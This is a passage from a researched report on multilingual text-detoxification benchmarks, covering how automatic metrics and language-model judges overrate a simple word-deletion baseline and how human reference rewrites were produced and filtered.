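| English | 0.956 | 0.630 | 0.820 | 0.960 |
| Russian | 0.971 | 0.750 | 0.824 | 0.830 |
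| Spanish | 0.972 | 0.830 | 0.811 | 0.890 |
| Ukrainian | 0.974 | 0.870 | 0.899 | 0.980 |
| Arabic | 0.974 | 0.920 | 0.875 | 0.920 |
| Hindi | 0.974 | 0.970 | 0.814 | 0.990 |
| Amharic | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.683 | 0.990 |
| German | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.920 |
| Chinese | 0.887 | 0.990 | 0.789 | 0.990 |

Delete had the highest automatic similarity score in every language except Chinese, where the team that returned its texts almost unchanged scored 0.999. The human references scored below Delete in all nine languages. In Amharic they scored only 0.683, although people judged that 99% of them kept the original meaning.

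LaBSE scores reflect some of the loss. Leaving out Chinese, the other eight languages rank in almost the same order on human and LaBSE scores, with English and Russian at the bottom and German and Amharic at the top. But the human scores for Delete range from 0.63 to 1.00, while the LaBSE scores range only from 0.956 to 0.989. Those LaBSE differences are small next to the gap between Delete and the human references, which is between 0.08 and 0.30 in these languages. LaBSE may therefore be useful for comparing deletion programs with each other, but it is misleading for comparing deletion with rewriting.

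Some researchers also use cosine similarity to decide whether a single text has kept its meaning. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes a dataset of hateful posts that a language model rewrote. The same model then judged, yes or no, whether each rewrite kept the meaning. The researchers compared its answers with a second test, which counted an original and its rewrite as having the same meaning if their similarity was above 0.70. They chose the threshold after looking at a sample of pairs.

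If their embedding model behaves like LaBSE, a threshold of 0.70 would catch very few of Delete's errors, since even the English outputs averaged 0.956. A threshold that suits one model may not suit another. Dementieva and colleagues got an average similarity of 0.937 from one embedding model and 0.888 from another for the same Hebrew sentence pairs.

### Shared letters as a measure of fluency

The 2024 fluency score also favoured copying. The organisers used ChrF, which compares an output with the human reference by counting the short sequences of characters that they share. Precision, $P$, is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference. Recall, $R$, is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the output. The 2024 version, ChrF1, gives them equal weight:

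$$\mathrm{ChrF1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The usual implementation uses sequences of one to six characters, but sequences of three are enough to show the problem. The sentence about Nancy ends in "I like to up people's fun" after deletion and "I like to ruin people's fun" in the human version. Ignoring spaces, the whole damaged sentence has 30 three-character sequences, and 26 of them are among the 32 in the human version. Precision is therefore 0.87, recall is 0.81 and the score is 0.84, even though the damaged sentence is missing the verb after "to".

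The original obscene sentence scores 0.79 by the same calculation. A fluent rewording such as "I'm Nancy and I enjoy spoiling things for everyone" would score far below both, because it shares few letter sequences with the reference.

ChrF thus gives high scores to copied text whenever the human rewriter changed only a word or two. Delete had one of the three highest ChrF scores, not counting the references, in seven of the nine languages. In English it ranked tenth on ChrF and had the lowest human fluency rating in the table. Its ChrF score of 0.691 was still higher than those of four systems with perfect human fluency ratings, which scored between 0.311 and 0.553.

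*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* criticises ChrF for penalising legitimate variation in wording and for ignoring how the output relates to the toxic original.

### How overlap makes up for toxicity

High enough similarity and fluency scores can make up for mediocre detoxification in the joint score, J, and in 2024 both of those scores rewarded overlap.

In English, for example, people gave the best joint score (0.907) to the 2024 team "cake", which used Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They gave Delete the worst (0.470). But the automatic J was higher for Delete (0.447) than for cake (0.408).

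| English, 2024 | Automatic STA | Automatic SIM | ChrF | Automatic J | Human joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team cake | 0.911 | 0.790 | 0.542 | 0.408 | 0.907 |
| Delete | 0.662 | 0.956 | 0.691 | 0.447 | 0.470 |

The chatbot's non-toxicity score was 38% higher than Delete's, but Delete's similarity score was 21% higher and its ChrF score 27% higher. Multiplied together, Delete's two advantages come to about 54%.

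In Chinese, Delete's automatic J score was 0.175, close to the best submitted score of 0.178 and about twice the chatbot's 0.086. Human raters preferred the chatbot, scoring it 0.838 and Delete 0.426.

Across all nine languages, Delete's average J was 0.302, ahead of nine of the 31 submissions. Duplicate, which leaves the text unchanged, averaged 0.126. J therefore penalised doing nothing, at least where the toxicity classifier recognised the originals as toxic. Duplicate scored only 0.061 in English, but in German, where the classifier judged many of the originals non-toxic, it scored 0.287, not far below Delete's 0.362.

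### The 2025 repairs

For 2025, Dementieva and colleagues changed the measures of similarity and fluency as well as the toxicity rule. The new similarity score also compares the output with the human reference. For a toxic source $s$, a generated text $g$ and a reference $r$,

$$\mathrm{SIM}(s,g,r) = w\cos(s,g) + (1-w)\cos(g,r)$$

where each cosine compares two LaBSE vectors. The overview doesn't give the weight $w$, but *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* tested the formula with $w = 0.4$, and the published scores fit that value. Unchanged English text should get $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.820 = 0.892$, which is exactly what Duplicate got.

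The change hardly affected Delete's advantage. Its English similarity was 0.882, higher than every submitted system's and below only Duplicate's (0.892) and the references' (0.928). Delete also scored higher than every submission in ten of the other fourteen languages.

Comparing outputs with a human reference does little to reveal lost meaning, because a careful human rewriter also keeps most of the original words. If Delete's English outputs were the same in both years, their similarity to the references was about 0.83, compared with 0.82 for the toxic originals, so deletion brought the texts hardly any closer to what a person would have written. Delete still scored higher than systems that rewrote the sentences because the formula gave a 40% weight to similarity to the original.

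The new fluency measure was a bigger improvement. The organisers replaced ChrF with XCOMET, a neural model for grading machine translations. XCOMET processes the source, output and reference together, so it can account for grammar and meaning instead of only matching letters. They used XCOMET-lite, a compressed version that keeps over 95% of the full model's performance and needs 60% less computation.

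Delete ranked in the middle of the table for English fluency under ChrF but last under XCOMET. Its output scored 0.663 on XCOMET, while the same sentences with their obscenities intact scored 0.739. Deletion also lowered the score by 0.11 in Chinese and 0.06 in French. In Japanese, where Delete removed almost nothing, the score did not change.

| Average automatic J | Duplicate | Delete | Human references |
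|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, nine languages | 0.126 | 0.302 | 0.608 |
| 2025, same nine languages | 0.475 | 0.536 | 0.854 |
| 2025, six new languages | 0.482 | 0.510 | 0.847 |

Delete's J was more than twice Duplicate's in 2024 but only about 13% higher in 2025, largely because unchanged text scores well under the new rules. Such text gets at least half marks for toxicity in every language, and its similarity averages about 0.9. In Amharic, returning the toxic texts unchanged earned a J of 0.461, the same as Delete and more than the 0.446 of ducanhhbtt, the team that fine-tuned Google's Gemma model and had the highest average over the nine languages.

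The 2025 ranking places Delete more sensibly in one respect. Every submitted system beat it on average over the nine languages, and in English it finished ahead of only Duplicate. But its low English rank came from its toxicity and fluency scores. Its similarity score, which is meant to detect lost meaning, still worked in its favor.

### A language model as judge

The organisers also had a language model compare the texts, and used its ratings for a second leaderboard in 2025.

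The organisers tested six models without fine-tuning, including GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, and fine-tuned two small ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B. They trained the small models on 12,279 pairs of toxic and detoxified texts, with human ratings from the 2024 task and the 2022 Russian competition, and used another 4,320 pairs from 2024 as a test set. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the model's main weights unchanged, so the organisers could make a separate judge for each criterion with little compute.

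The prompts closely follow the questions that people answered in 2024. The meaning prompt gives an example of each answer. The "yes" example replaces "behave like an asshole" with "act so bad". The "no" example turns a statement that a political party is "a gang of idiots" into "They just dont know their stuff". This is a strict standard, since the "no" rewrite keeps most of the criticism and mainly loses the name of its target.

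The organisers chose the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B because its ratings of both meaning and toxicity agreed with human ratings better than the other models' did in most languages. Its agreement was still limited, as no model's correlation with human ratings of meaning reaches 0.7 in any language in the chart of results.

In English, this judge detected the loss of meaning that LaBSE had missed. It gave Delete 0.768 for meaning, the lowest score of all 21 entries, and the next lowest was 0.867. It gave OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the organisers' baselines, 0.995, although LaBSE similarity was lower for o3-mini (0.768) than for Delete (0.882). A system that rewrites freely can therefore preserve meaning well and still get a poor cosine score.

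But the judge was much less successful outside English. The next table covers the four languages where people found the largest difference in meaning between Delete and the human references.

| Language | Delete, judge | References, judge | Delete, people | References, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.768 | 0.960 | 0.630 | 0.960 |
| Ukrainian | 0.903 | 0.843 | 0.870 | 0.980 |
| Russian | 0.927 | 0.842 | 0.750 | 0.830 |
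| Spanish | 0.882 | 0.870 | 0.830 | 0.890 |

In Ukrainian, Russian and Spanish, people rated the references higher than Delete for keeping the meaning, but the judge rated Delete higher. Each score comes from 100 texts, so the Spanish reversal could easily be chance. The other two are less likely to be, because Delete went from 11 points behind with people to 6 ahead with the judge in Ukrainian, and from 8 behind to about 8 ahead in Russian.

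The success in English isn't fully independent evidence either, because the judge was trained on human ratings of the 2024 systems' outputs, probably including Delete's. It had no such ratings for the six new languages. In Hebrew, it scored Delete at 0.977 for meaning and the human references at 0.580. The Hebrew rewriters may have changed a great deal, but a bias toward overlap would produce the same result.

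The judge separated Delete from unchanged text (Duplicate) more clearly than the automatic measures did. With the judge's ratings for toxicity and meaning, and XCOMET for fluency, the joint score averaged 0.558 for Delete and 0.432 for Duplicate over the nine languages, a gap about twice as large as with the automatic measures.

### Why the organisers didn't use a judge for fluency

The organisers had wanted a language model to judge fluency too, but the imbalanced training data made this hard. People had rated 11,295 of the detoxified texts as at least as fluent as the originals and 984 as less fluent. The lenient rule for scoring these ratings contributed to the imbalance. A model could be right 92% of the time by always answering "at least as fluent", and the fine-tuned models learned to do this.

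The models without fine-tuning did little better. Their correlations with human fluency ratings stayed below 0.35, so Dementieva and colleagues considered none of them suitable and kept XCOMET.

The prompt may have been part of the problem. Its example of a "partially" fluent text is "The cat sat on the mat dog argh adfsdf", and its example of a text that isn't fluent at all is mostly random characters. Compared with these, a sentence that lacks only a noun might look perfectly fluent. The prompt also gives the model one text at a time, whereas the final human score depends on a comparison with the original.

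### Testing the measures against people

Researchers knew well before 2024 that automatic scores were unreliable for this task. In a 2022 study, Logacheva and colleagues found that automatic scores correlated only weakly with human judgments, and that the correlation depended on the type of model that had produced the text. The automatic measures tended to be less reliable for better models, so they helped least in choosing among the best systems.

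The same study concluded that ChrF could stand in for human evaluation "to some extent", as could BERTScore, which compares texts by the embeddings of their individual words. The organisers of the 2024 task cited earlier evidence in favour of measures based on human references when they adopted ChrF, but they used ChrF only to measure fluency, and it turned out to be badly suited to that.

The broadest test so far is *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, from the LREC conference in May 2026. It reports how closely each automatic measure followed the human ratings from the 2024 task in all nine languages.

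ChrF scores had almost no correlation with human ratings of fluency in seven languages, including English. The XCOMET models did better, and the compressed version was about as good as the largest, which has 10.7 billion parameters. For meaning, ChrF did roughly as well as LaBSE, which makes sense because both depend heavily on how many of the original words are kept.

In the same study, the 2025 similarity formula followed human ratings of meaning slightly less well than the earlier measure in Amharic, Arabic, German, Hindi and Russian, and better in English, Spanish and Ukrainian. Most of the differences were insignificant. The researchers still prefer the new formula because it uses both the original and the reference, but their results give little reason to expect it to detect lost meaning any better.

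The old joint score, which multiplied ChrF, LaBSE similarity and the toxicity classifier's score, had the lowest correlation with human judgement in every language. The new one, which replaces ChrF with XCOMET, had the highest in five. In English, Spanish, Ukrainian and Chinese, the joint score correlated slightly better with human judgement when it left out LaBSE, the separate measure of meaning, and multiplied only XCOMET and toxicity.

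The researchers also compared their formulas with language models given only a prompt. The similarity formula was better at judging meaning in Amharic, Arabic, Chinese, German and Hindi, while two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini, were better in English, Russian and Spanish. People found that Delete had lost the most meaning in those last three languages, which suggests that a language model helps most where more meaning has been lost. But those languages also have plenty of training text, so the models may simply work better in them.

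For practical use, the study recommends XCOMET-lite for fluency and meaning and GPT-4.1 mini for toxicity. This combination improved the joint correlation in Amharic, English, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian. But it did worse than the researchers' own formula on a separate set of Russian ratings from 2022, so the best measure depended on the data even within one language. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well be better judges.

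A measure could correlate well with the ratings overall and still overrate Delete, which contributes only about one text in twenty. The ratings cover 20 sets of outputs, most of them from neural models that rewrite sentences. The study reports correlations for each language but not for each type of system, so it doesn't show whether XCOMET or GPT-4.1 mini would detect a reversal like the one about the bank.

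*AraDetox* (2026), which presents a dataset of Arabic posts in several dialects, says that automatic measures can't directly establish whether a rewrite has removed the offence and kept the meaning. Three native speakers therefore rated rewrites by GPT and Gemini models on both, and checked whether the models had added anything new. GPT's rewrites tended to be longer, but they kept the meaning about as well as Gemini's. A measure based on word overlap would tend to penalise the extra words whether or not they changed the meaning.

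### When teams aim at the score

A public leaderboard makes a flawed measure more harmful, because competitors can tune their systems to it. The tuning that Dementieva and colleagues warned of in 2024 involved similarity as well as toxicity. Team SmurfCat chose its rewrites partly by their similarity scores, and Sushko used LaBSE to filter artificial training examples. Tuning a system for high cosine similarity rewards changing as few words as possible, which makes the system more like Delete.

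A Llama-3 system from a team called SomethingAwful came first in the human ratings, though it was only sixth in the automatic ranking. SmurfCat, which led the automatic ranking, came second in the human ratings.

Teams could still optimize for the automatic scores in 2025. MetaDetox generated several rewrites of each text and picked one based on semantic similarity and toxicity. Over the nine earlier languages, it came within 0.0002 of first place in the automatic ranking and placed first in the ranking based on the language-model judge. There were no human ratings that year, so it is hard to tell how much of its success came from writing better rewrites and how much from choosing the ones that scored well.

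None of the five tasks at PAN 2026 is on detoxification. In *Overview of PAN 2026*, Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) call the detoxification task "quite successful" but say that the organisers left it out that year because they are still analysing the lessons of the earlier editions.

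## What human rewriters do and which texts they leave out

In 2024 and 2025, the automatic scores compared each system's output with a human reference. If the people who wrote the references mostly deleted words, those scores would favour Delete. They also left some toxic texts out of the benchmarks, which affects how difficult the benchmarks are for deletion.

### How people build a parallel corpus

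Most of the corpora follow a procedure that Logacheva and colleagues designed for ParaDetox, their English corpus. Crowd workers do three separate tasks:

1. A worker rewrites a toxic sentence so that it doesn't sound offensive but means the same, or chooses "I can't rewrite the text" and can give a reason.
2. Workers see the original next to the rewrite and say whether the two mean the same.
3. Workers see the rewrite alone and say whether it contains offences or swear words.

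Three to five people answered each check, and the researchers kept only answers with an estimated confidence above 90%. They paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and for a refusal only if at least one other worker had refused the same sentence.

This payment rule probably encourages small edits, which are quick to type and unlikely to fail the meaning check. Workers had no instructions about how much to change, yet they made only 1.36 changes per sentence on average, counting adjacent changed words as one change. The average sentence shrank from 12.1 to 10.4 tokens, so many of the changes must have been deletions.

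The meaning check also helps explain the English references' high meaning score (0.96) in the 2024 human evaluation. Most of them had already passed a check on nearly the same question that the raters answered.

*MultiParaDetox* (2024) extended the procedure to Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish. For most other languages, the organisers relied on small teams of native speakers, whose methods varied. Three Italian annotators reviewed the rewrites together and kept only texts they all agreed on. For Hebrew, a language model drafted the rewrites and people corrected them, checking for missing content and excessive softening. One French annotator wrote every reference by hand because early tests with language models had produced biased results.

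### How often the references delete

Dementieva and colleagues examined 1,000 sentence pairs in each of nine languages. They showed GPT-4 both versions of a sentence, asked it to describe briefly how one had become the other, and searched its answers for words such as "remove", "replace" and "add".

| Language | Deleted | Rephrased | Inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| Hindi | 47% | 44% | 9% |
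| Amharic | 45% | 44% | 11% |
| German | 44% | 48% | 8% |
| Ukrainian | 37% | 59% | 4% |
| Arabic | 35% | 55% | 10% |
| English | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| Russian | 23% | 71% | 6% |
| Chinese | 14% | 84% | 2% |

Averaged over the nine languages, about 37% of the edits were deletions and 55% were rephrasings. Deletion was clearly the most common edit only in Spanish. The researchers write that people deleted and rephrased equally often in Arabic and Ukrainian, but rephrasing is at least 20 percentage points ahead in both languages in their own figures.

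These are shares of edits, so they don't show how many references are pure deletions, but some are. One English worker turned "what exactly is your f\*cking problem here?" into "What exactly is your problem here?", which is what Delete would produce. A Hindi annotator removed only an insult to the reader from a claim that the cricketer Dhoni is better than Kohli.

Rephrasing doesn't always keep more meaning than deletion. In "so why would anyone believe this moron?", one worker replaced "moron" with "person". This keeps the sentence grammatical, which deletion wouldn't, but both remove the opinion of the man. Other replacements keep the criticism, as when a Chinese insult that translates as "old double standard dog" became "someone who always views things with a double standard".

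Logacheva and colleagues counted the English edits with a text-comparison program instead of a language model. Deletions made up 45% of the edits to sentences from Reddit, 38% from Twitter and 32% from Jigsaw, a public collection of toxic comments. These figures include workers' trivial edits, such as corrections to typos and punctuation.

Removing or replacing one of a handful of common swear words accounted for 28% of the workers' edits for Reddit and 22% for Twitter, but only 3% for Jigsaw. A short list of swear words would therefore cover almost none of the edits to the Jigsaw sentences, which workers also found the hardest to rewrite.

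### Whether the references favour Delete

Some evidence suggests that human deletions raise Delete's scores. In 2022, Logacheva and colleagues compared outputs with human-written references using BLEU, which counts the word sequences that two texts share. The toxic originals scored 53.9 and Delete scored 61.2, higher than every system except those trained on ParaDetox. The researchers attribute this to the workers' tendency to just remove or replace swear words.

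A BART text-generation model trained on paraphrases from another source scored only 46.6 for closeness to the references. Yet raters found half of its outputs non-toxic, faithful and fluent, compared with 21% of Delete's. Closeness to the references therefore did not reliably predict which system people would prefer.

In the later study of nine languages, Delete's ChrF score was at most 0.021 higher than the unchanged text's. The gain was 0.014 in Spanish, where people deleted most often, and in German and Chinese Delete scored slightly lower than the unchanged text.

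If Delete had removed the same words as the annotators, its gain should have been larger, at least in Spanish. Its word lists presumably missed many of those words. Most of Delete's advantage on these scores therefore comes from keeping wording that the references also keep.

### Deletion as a last resort

For the 2025 task, Dementieva and colleagues told the people responsible for each language that annotators should look for a neutral phrasing first and delete toxic words only if they couldn't find one. The Italian team repeated the rule in its own guidelines.

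It is unclear whether the rule worked. The organisers describe how each of the six new corpora was made but don't say what share of the edits were deletions. The nine earlier languages kept their 2024 references, so the rule can't have affected those.

The 2024 Chinese data are weak evidence that instructions affect how often annotators delete words. Dementieva and colleagues advised the Chinese annotators to keep the main content and rewrite the toxic words politely, and Chinese has the lowest share of deletions in the table. But the Hindi annotators also had instructions to rewrite without changing the meaning, and nearly half of their edits were deletions. Differences between the languages, or between the kinds of insult in each dataset, could explain the gap just as well.

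Avoiding deletion also has drawbacks. The Chinese references tend to be longer than the originals, and some are clumsy, at least in translation. A sentence about a "sycophant" who gave a woman confidence became one about "someone who gives one-sidedly". The rule against deletion makes sense for nouns and verbs that a sentence needs, but deleting an optional swear word is often the best edit.

### Texts that nobody rewrote

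Some toxic sentences cannot be made civil without changing their meaning. Logacheva and colleagues give the example "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?", whose whole point is the insult. They preferred to leave such sentences out, and warned that workers who had to rewrite everything would produce many poor rewrites. The later corpora also let annotators skip texts.

| Language | Toxic texts considered | Kept | Share kept |
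|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1,380 | 1,031 | 75% |
| English | 21,000 | 12,610 | 60% |
| Arabic | 2,100 | 1,181 | 56% |
| Hindi | 2,328 | 1,007 | 43% |
| Amharic | 2,995 | 1,000 | 33% |
| German | 3,521 | 1,103 | 31% |
| Japanese | 3,488 | 600 | 17% |

Some texts were left out for reasons other than being too toxic to rewrite. English workers also refused sentences that they found unclear or inoffensive, and other English sentences were dropped because their rewrites failed a check. Amharic annotators could reject a tweet as hate speech, as normal speech or as impossible to classify. The Japanese annotator skipped texts that were either entirely toxic or not toxic at all. Most of the skipped texts were entirely toxic, which the organisers attribute to the source, an anonymous discussion forum.

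In several languages, the organisers removed the worst material before anyone tried to rewrite it. The Hindi team left out posts labelled as hate speech, and the Italian team excluded tweets that were too severe.

For French, the organisers used the language model Llama-3.1-70B to judge whether each sentence could be detoxified. It rejected about half of the Reddit sentences with a toxicity score of 75 or more out of 100, but only 22% of those scoring between 50 and 75. A model may well reject sentences that a person could rewrite, but the screening left the French benchmark with milder texts than the collection it came from.

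Excluding the texts that workers refused to rewrite makes Delete look better, because it removes many of the sentences that deletion damages most. For example, workers refused to rewrite "they simply are too stupid to do otherwise", which deletion would turn into "they simply are too to do otherwise", and "we are country of losers and abusers", which it could reduce to "we are country of and". The benchmarks therefore test deletion mainly on texts whose style and content can be separated, so deletion probably loses meaning more often in ordinary toxic comments than it did in the human evaluations.

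A benchmark that needs references can reasonably leave these texts out, since nobody can write a good reference for them. A moderation system can't leave them out, and Delete edits a message that is nothing but an insult in the same way as one with an optional swear word. *Text Detoxification with Parallel Data*, a project page for the ParaDetox corpora, reports that the researchers released the sentences workers had refused, so that others can train a classifier to recognise text that can't be detoxified. As a partial remedy, a platform could use such a classifier to decide when not to apply Delete.

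Whether a text counts as detoxifiable depends partly on how much of the writer's opinion the annotator is willing to discard, so a classifier that identifies detoxifiable texts would have to learn a blurred boundary. One worker replaced "idiots" with "people" in "some idiots no longer believe in national sovereignty". But nobody who tried could rewrite a sentence claiming that one would have to be "a complete idiot" to support the Republican ticket.

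Some unsuitable texts also stayed in the data. In *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that the Chinese data, which Xintong Wang had helped to produce, contain many sentences with hate speech or attacks on identity groups, and that these make the results misleading. For their own corpus, the researchers removed such sentences and checked the remaining candidates by hand, which left 5,132 that seemed suitable. Annotators reviewing draft rewrites of these then discarded 2,856 (56%) as too toxic, which suggests that it is hard to tell whether a text can be detoxified until someone tries.

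### How much the references change

Human references lose meaning too. In the 2025 task, the organisers asked Qwen2.5-72B, a language model, to compare the 600 French references with their originals. It rated 96% of the references as not offensive. Its ratings of how well they preserved content were less uniform:

| Rating | Share of references |
|---|---|
| Same content | 10.8% |
| Slight change in tone | 61.6% |
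| Reduced emotional intensity | 24.3% |
| Content not fully preserved | 3.0% |
| Content not preserved | 0.3% |

The organisers read this as strong preservation of content, and 96.7% of the references did preserve it if tone and emotion don't count. If weaker emotion counts as a loss, 27.6% lost something. The scale rates content and tone together, and a rewrite that removes an insult almost has to change the tone, so even an ideal one could hardly earn the top rating. The ratings also come from one model, not from French readers.

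Some references in other languages lose content as well as tone. One Arabic text reads, in the published translation, "Although you are fu\*\*ing bastard, I agree with you". Its reference drops the concession and keeps only "I agree with you". An Amharic writer hopes that God will kill a politician and adds that "this filthy one will never be elected". The reference softens the curse to a wish for God's judgement and omits the prediction. Deleting only "filthy" would have preserved more of the content by keeping that prediction.

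Workers rewriting English texts sometimes changed words that weren't toxic. They replaced "dead", "murder" and "penis" with euphemisms, and made colloquial phrases more formal. Logacheva and colleagues conclude that these workers regarded any sensitive topic as inappropriate.

On the whole, though, the references keep the writer's disapproval. When GPT-4 described the sentiment of each text in the nine-language study, its most frequent label in every language was "hostile" for the originals and "negative" for the references.

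*AraDetox* used three sentiment classifiers to test 400 of the Arabic pairs. They classed only about a tenth of the toxic originals as negative. In the detoxified versions that share was 1.2 to 2.4 percentage points lower, a relative fall of between 11% and 24%. The low starting share suggests that these classifiers miss much of what makes a text hostile, so they are a weak test of whether anger survives.

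### Whether lost anger is lost content

Wang and colleagues argue that anger and sarcasm are part of what a person means, not just style. Their example is a customer who complains about a slow delivery using words such as "trash" or "idiot". A keyword filter blocks the message, while a detoxification model makes it so polite that the customer service agent misjudges how dissatisfied the customer is. The researchers want to remove the insults but keep the complaint sounding angry.

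In a test of this view, annotators saw two rewrites of each of 100 toxic texts, one that kept the emotional tone and one that was excessively polite. Asked which better preserved the writer's intent while removing the toxicity, they chose the version that kept the tone in 79 cases. Because they were judging intent, the result shows that people think politeness can distort a message, but not that they would rather receive the angrier version. It also provides little evidence about Delete, which never adds politeness.

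Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, measured what readers can no longer detect in a message after a writing assistant has polished it. For each tenth of a message that the assistant rewrote, readers lost 9.7% of the signal for the original's toxicity, 7.8% for its politeness, and less than 1% for sentiment, topic, irony and empathy. A mildly dismissive comment and a hostile one could read alike after polishing. A reader retrained on polished text, evidently a model, recovered only 39% of the lost toxicity signal.

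A defender of detoxification can cite this result to argue that if sentiment and topic survive, so does the message, and that the method is supposed to remove the toxicity signal. A critic can reply that the recipient needs to know whether the sender is mildly irritated or seething, especially if the sender might act on that anger. The study examined polishing by four language models, so it doesn't show how much of the signal a few deletions would remove.

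The opposite answer, that anger is style, follows from the purpose of the task, since a system can't remove a text's aggression and still preserve everything the text expresses. The French organisers therefore treat lower aggressiveness as a sign of effective detoxification, and the Russian guidelines from 2021 told annotators not to penalise the loss of offensive implications. Potts's theory partly supports this view, because a swear word can express anger without changing what the sentence asserts.

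A writer's anger can be useful to a reader. *AraDetox* warns that detoxification can weaken a writer's stance, sanitise legitimate political expression and remove evidence of abuse. It prompted models to keep the sentiment of each post while removing insults and threats, which assumes that a writer can be plainly negative without being abusive.

That distinction gives a workable standard. A rewrite may lower the intensity of an emotion but should keep its direction and target. An angry complaint about a delivery can become a calmer complaint about the same delivery, but not a neutral remark. Deleting "damn" from "the damn bus is late again" meets this standard, but deleting "shitty" from "What a shitty year" doesn't. Replacing "moron" with "person" also fails when nothing else in the sentence expresses the criticism, even though a careful human rewriter made that change.

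## Whether rewriting keeps more meaning than deletion

In English, good rewriting systems keep far more meaning than deletion. In the 2024 human evaluation, raters thought Delete changed the meaning of 37 of 100 English texts, while eight of the 17 submitted systems changed the meaning of 10 or fewer. In most other languages, Delete kept meaning better than most of the rewriters, partly because it left many texts unchanged.

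### From filling a gap to rewriting the sentence

Rewriting methods differ in how much of a sentence they can change. The most restricted is condBERT, which replaces only the toxic words. Dale, Voronov and colleagues published an English version in *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (2021). It ranks BERT's suggested replacements lower if they are toxic and higher if their embeddings are close to the original word's. It can also replace one word with several.

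The preference for similar words matters because BERT predicts words that fit the context, and opposites often fit equally well. In the invented sentence "That was a shitty film", either "terrible" or "wonderful" could grammatically replace "shitty". When the similarity check fails, the output can reverse the writer's opinion, as when condBERT replaced "idiotic" with "very interesting".

Some sentences have no suitable replacement for the toxic word. Dementieva and colleagues give the Spanish example "Este país se va a la m\*\*rda", an obscene way of saying that the country is going to ruin. Deleting the obscene word would leave the unfinished "Este país se va a la", and few single words could replace it naturally. The human rewriter replaced the whole sentence with "Cosas van muy mal en este país" ("Things are going very badly in this country").

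ParaGeDi, from the same 2021 study, can make changes of this size. It starts with a paraphraser, a model trained to restate a sentence in other words, and steers it away from toxic language. The paraphraser writes one token at a time. At each step, a small language model that has learned from toxic and non-toxic text estimates how likely each possible next token is to belong to a non-toxic sentence. The program multiplies the two probabilities:

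$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, c) \propto P_{\text{para}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\cdot P(c \mid y_{\leq t})^{w}$$

Here $x$ is the toxic input, $y_t$ is the next token, $c$ is the non-toxic style, and $w$ sets how strongly the program steers.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a paraphraser is choosing a word for the target of an insult and gives "moron" a probability of 0.6, "fool" 0.3 and "person" 0.1. The style model scores the same words 0.02, 0.3 and 0.95 for being non-toxic. With $w = 1$, the final probabilities are about 6% for "moron", 46% for "fool" and 48% for "person". With $w = 2$, "person" rises to 77%. Stronger steering can therefore push the output towards a word that drops the criticism.

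Neither method needs pairs of toxic and civil sentences for training. Both did better than earlier style transfer systems on the 2021 study's automatic measures, but human raters in 2022 scored condBERT below Delete. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) describes the two methods as the benchmarks of their time and adds that training on the ParaDetox pairs later brought a substantial improvement.

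Fine-tuning on a parallel corpus uses examples instead of steering. A text-generation model such as BART (for English) or mT0 (for many languages) is given a toxic sentence, and training adjusts its weights to make the human-written rewrite more probable. The model therefore learns how much to change from the annotators' rewrites, so if they mostly made small edits, it will tend to do the same.

Prompting constrains the rewrite the least. The user describes the task to a large language model, often with a few examples, and the model generates a new version of the text. This requires no training on detoxification, but nothing forces the new version to stay close to the original.

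### Human scores for rewriters in 2024

In English, every submitted system scored higher for keeping the meaning than Delete, which scored 0.630. The submitted systems ranged from 0.710 to 0.980, and team MarSanAI's Mistral model scored highest. A team using GPT-3.5 scored 0.950, and team cake's Kimi chatbot scored 0.940. BART, which the organisers had fine-tuned on ParaDetox, scored 0.820.

All the raters judged versions of the same 100 texts. Eight systems lost the meaning of only 2 to 10 texts each, so at least 27 of Delete's 37 losses could have been avoided with 2024 technology. These systems also removed more toxicity than Delete, so they didn't preserve the meaning by leaving the text alone.

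The next table compares the meaning scores in all nine languages.

| Language | Delete | Best submitted system | Systems that beat Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.630 | 0.980 | 17 of 17 |
| Russian | 0.750 | 0.870 | 8 of 17 |
| Spanish | 0.830 | 0.940 | 6 of 15 |
| Arabic | 0.920 | 0.990 | 2 of 15 |
| Ukrainian | 0.870 | 0.900 | 1 of 15 |
| Chinese | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1 of 15 |
| German | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0 of 15 |
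| Hindi | 0.970 | 0.940 | 0 of 15 |
| Amharic | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 of 15 |

Rewriting systems did best against Delete in the languages where deletion lost the most meaning. They had almost no room to improve where Delete scored 0.97 or more. The only system that beat Delete in Chinese returned its texts nearly unchanged.

The Ukrainian results are the hardest to reconcile with the view that rewriting keeps more meaning than deletion. Delete changed the meaning of 13 texts. Only one submission, SmurfCat's fine-tuned mT0 model, did better, with 10, and the next best changed 23. The human references changed only 2, so faithful rewriting was possible.

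Averaged over the nine languages, Delete kept meaning slightly better than every other system that covered all nine, but it removed much less toxicity.

| System | Method | STA | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | people | 0.948 | 0.941 |
| Delete | word list | 0.706 | 0.883 |
| VitalyProtasov | fine-tuned mT0-large | 0.897 | 0.881 |
| SomethingAwful | prompted Llama 3, with mT0 for Amharic | 0.922 | 0.872 |
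| SmurfCat | fine-tuned mT0-XL | 0.894 | 0.872 |
| nikita.sushko | mT0-XL, partly trained on data edited by deletion | 0.900 | 0.870 |
| mkrisnai | prompted GPT-3.5 | 0.816 | 0.840 |

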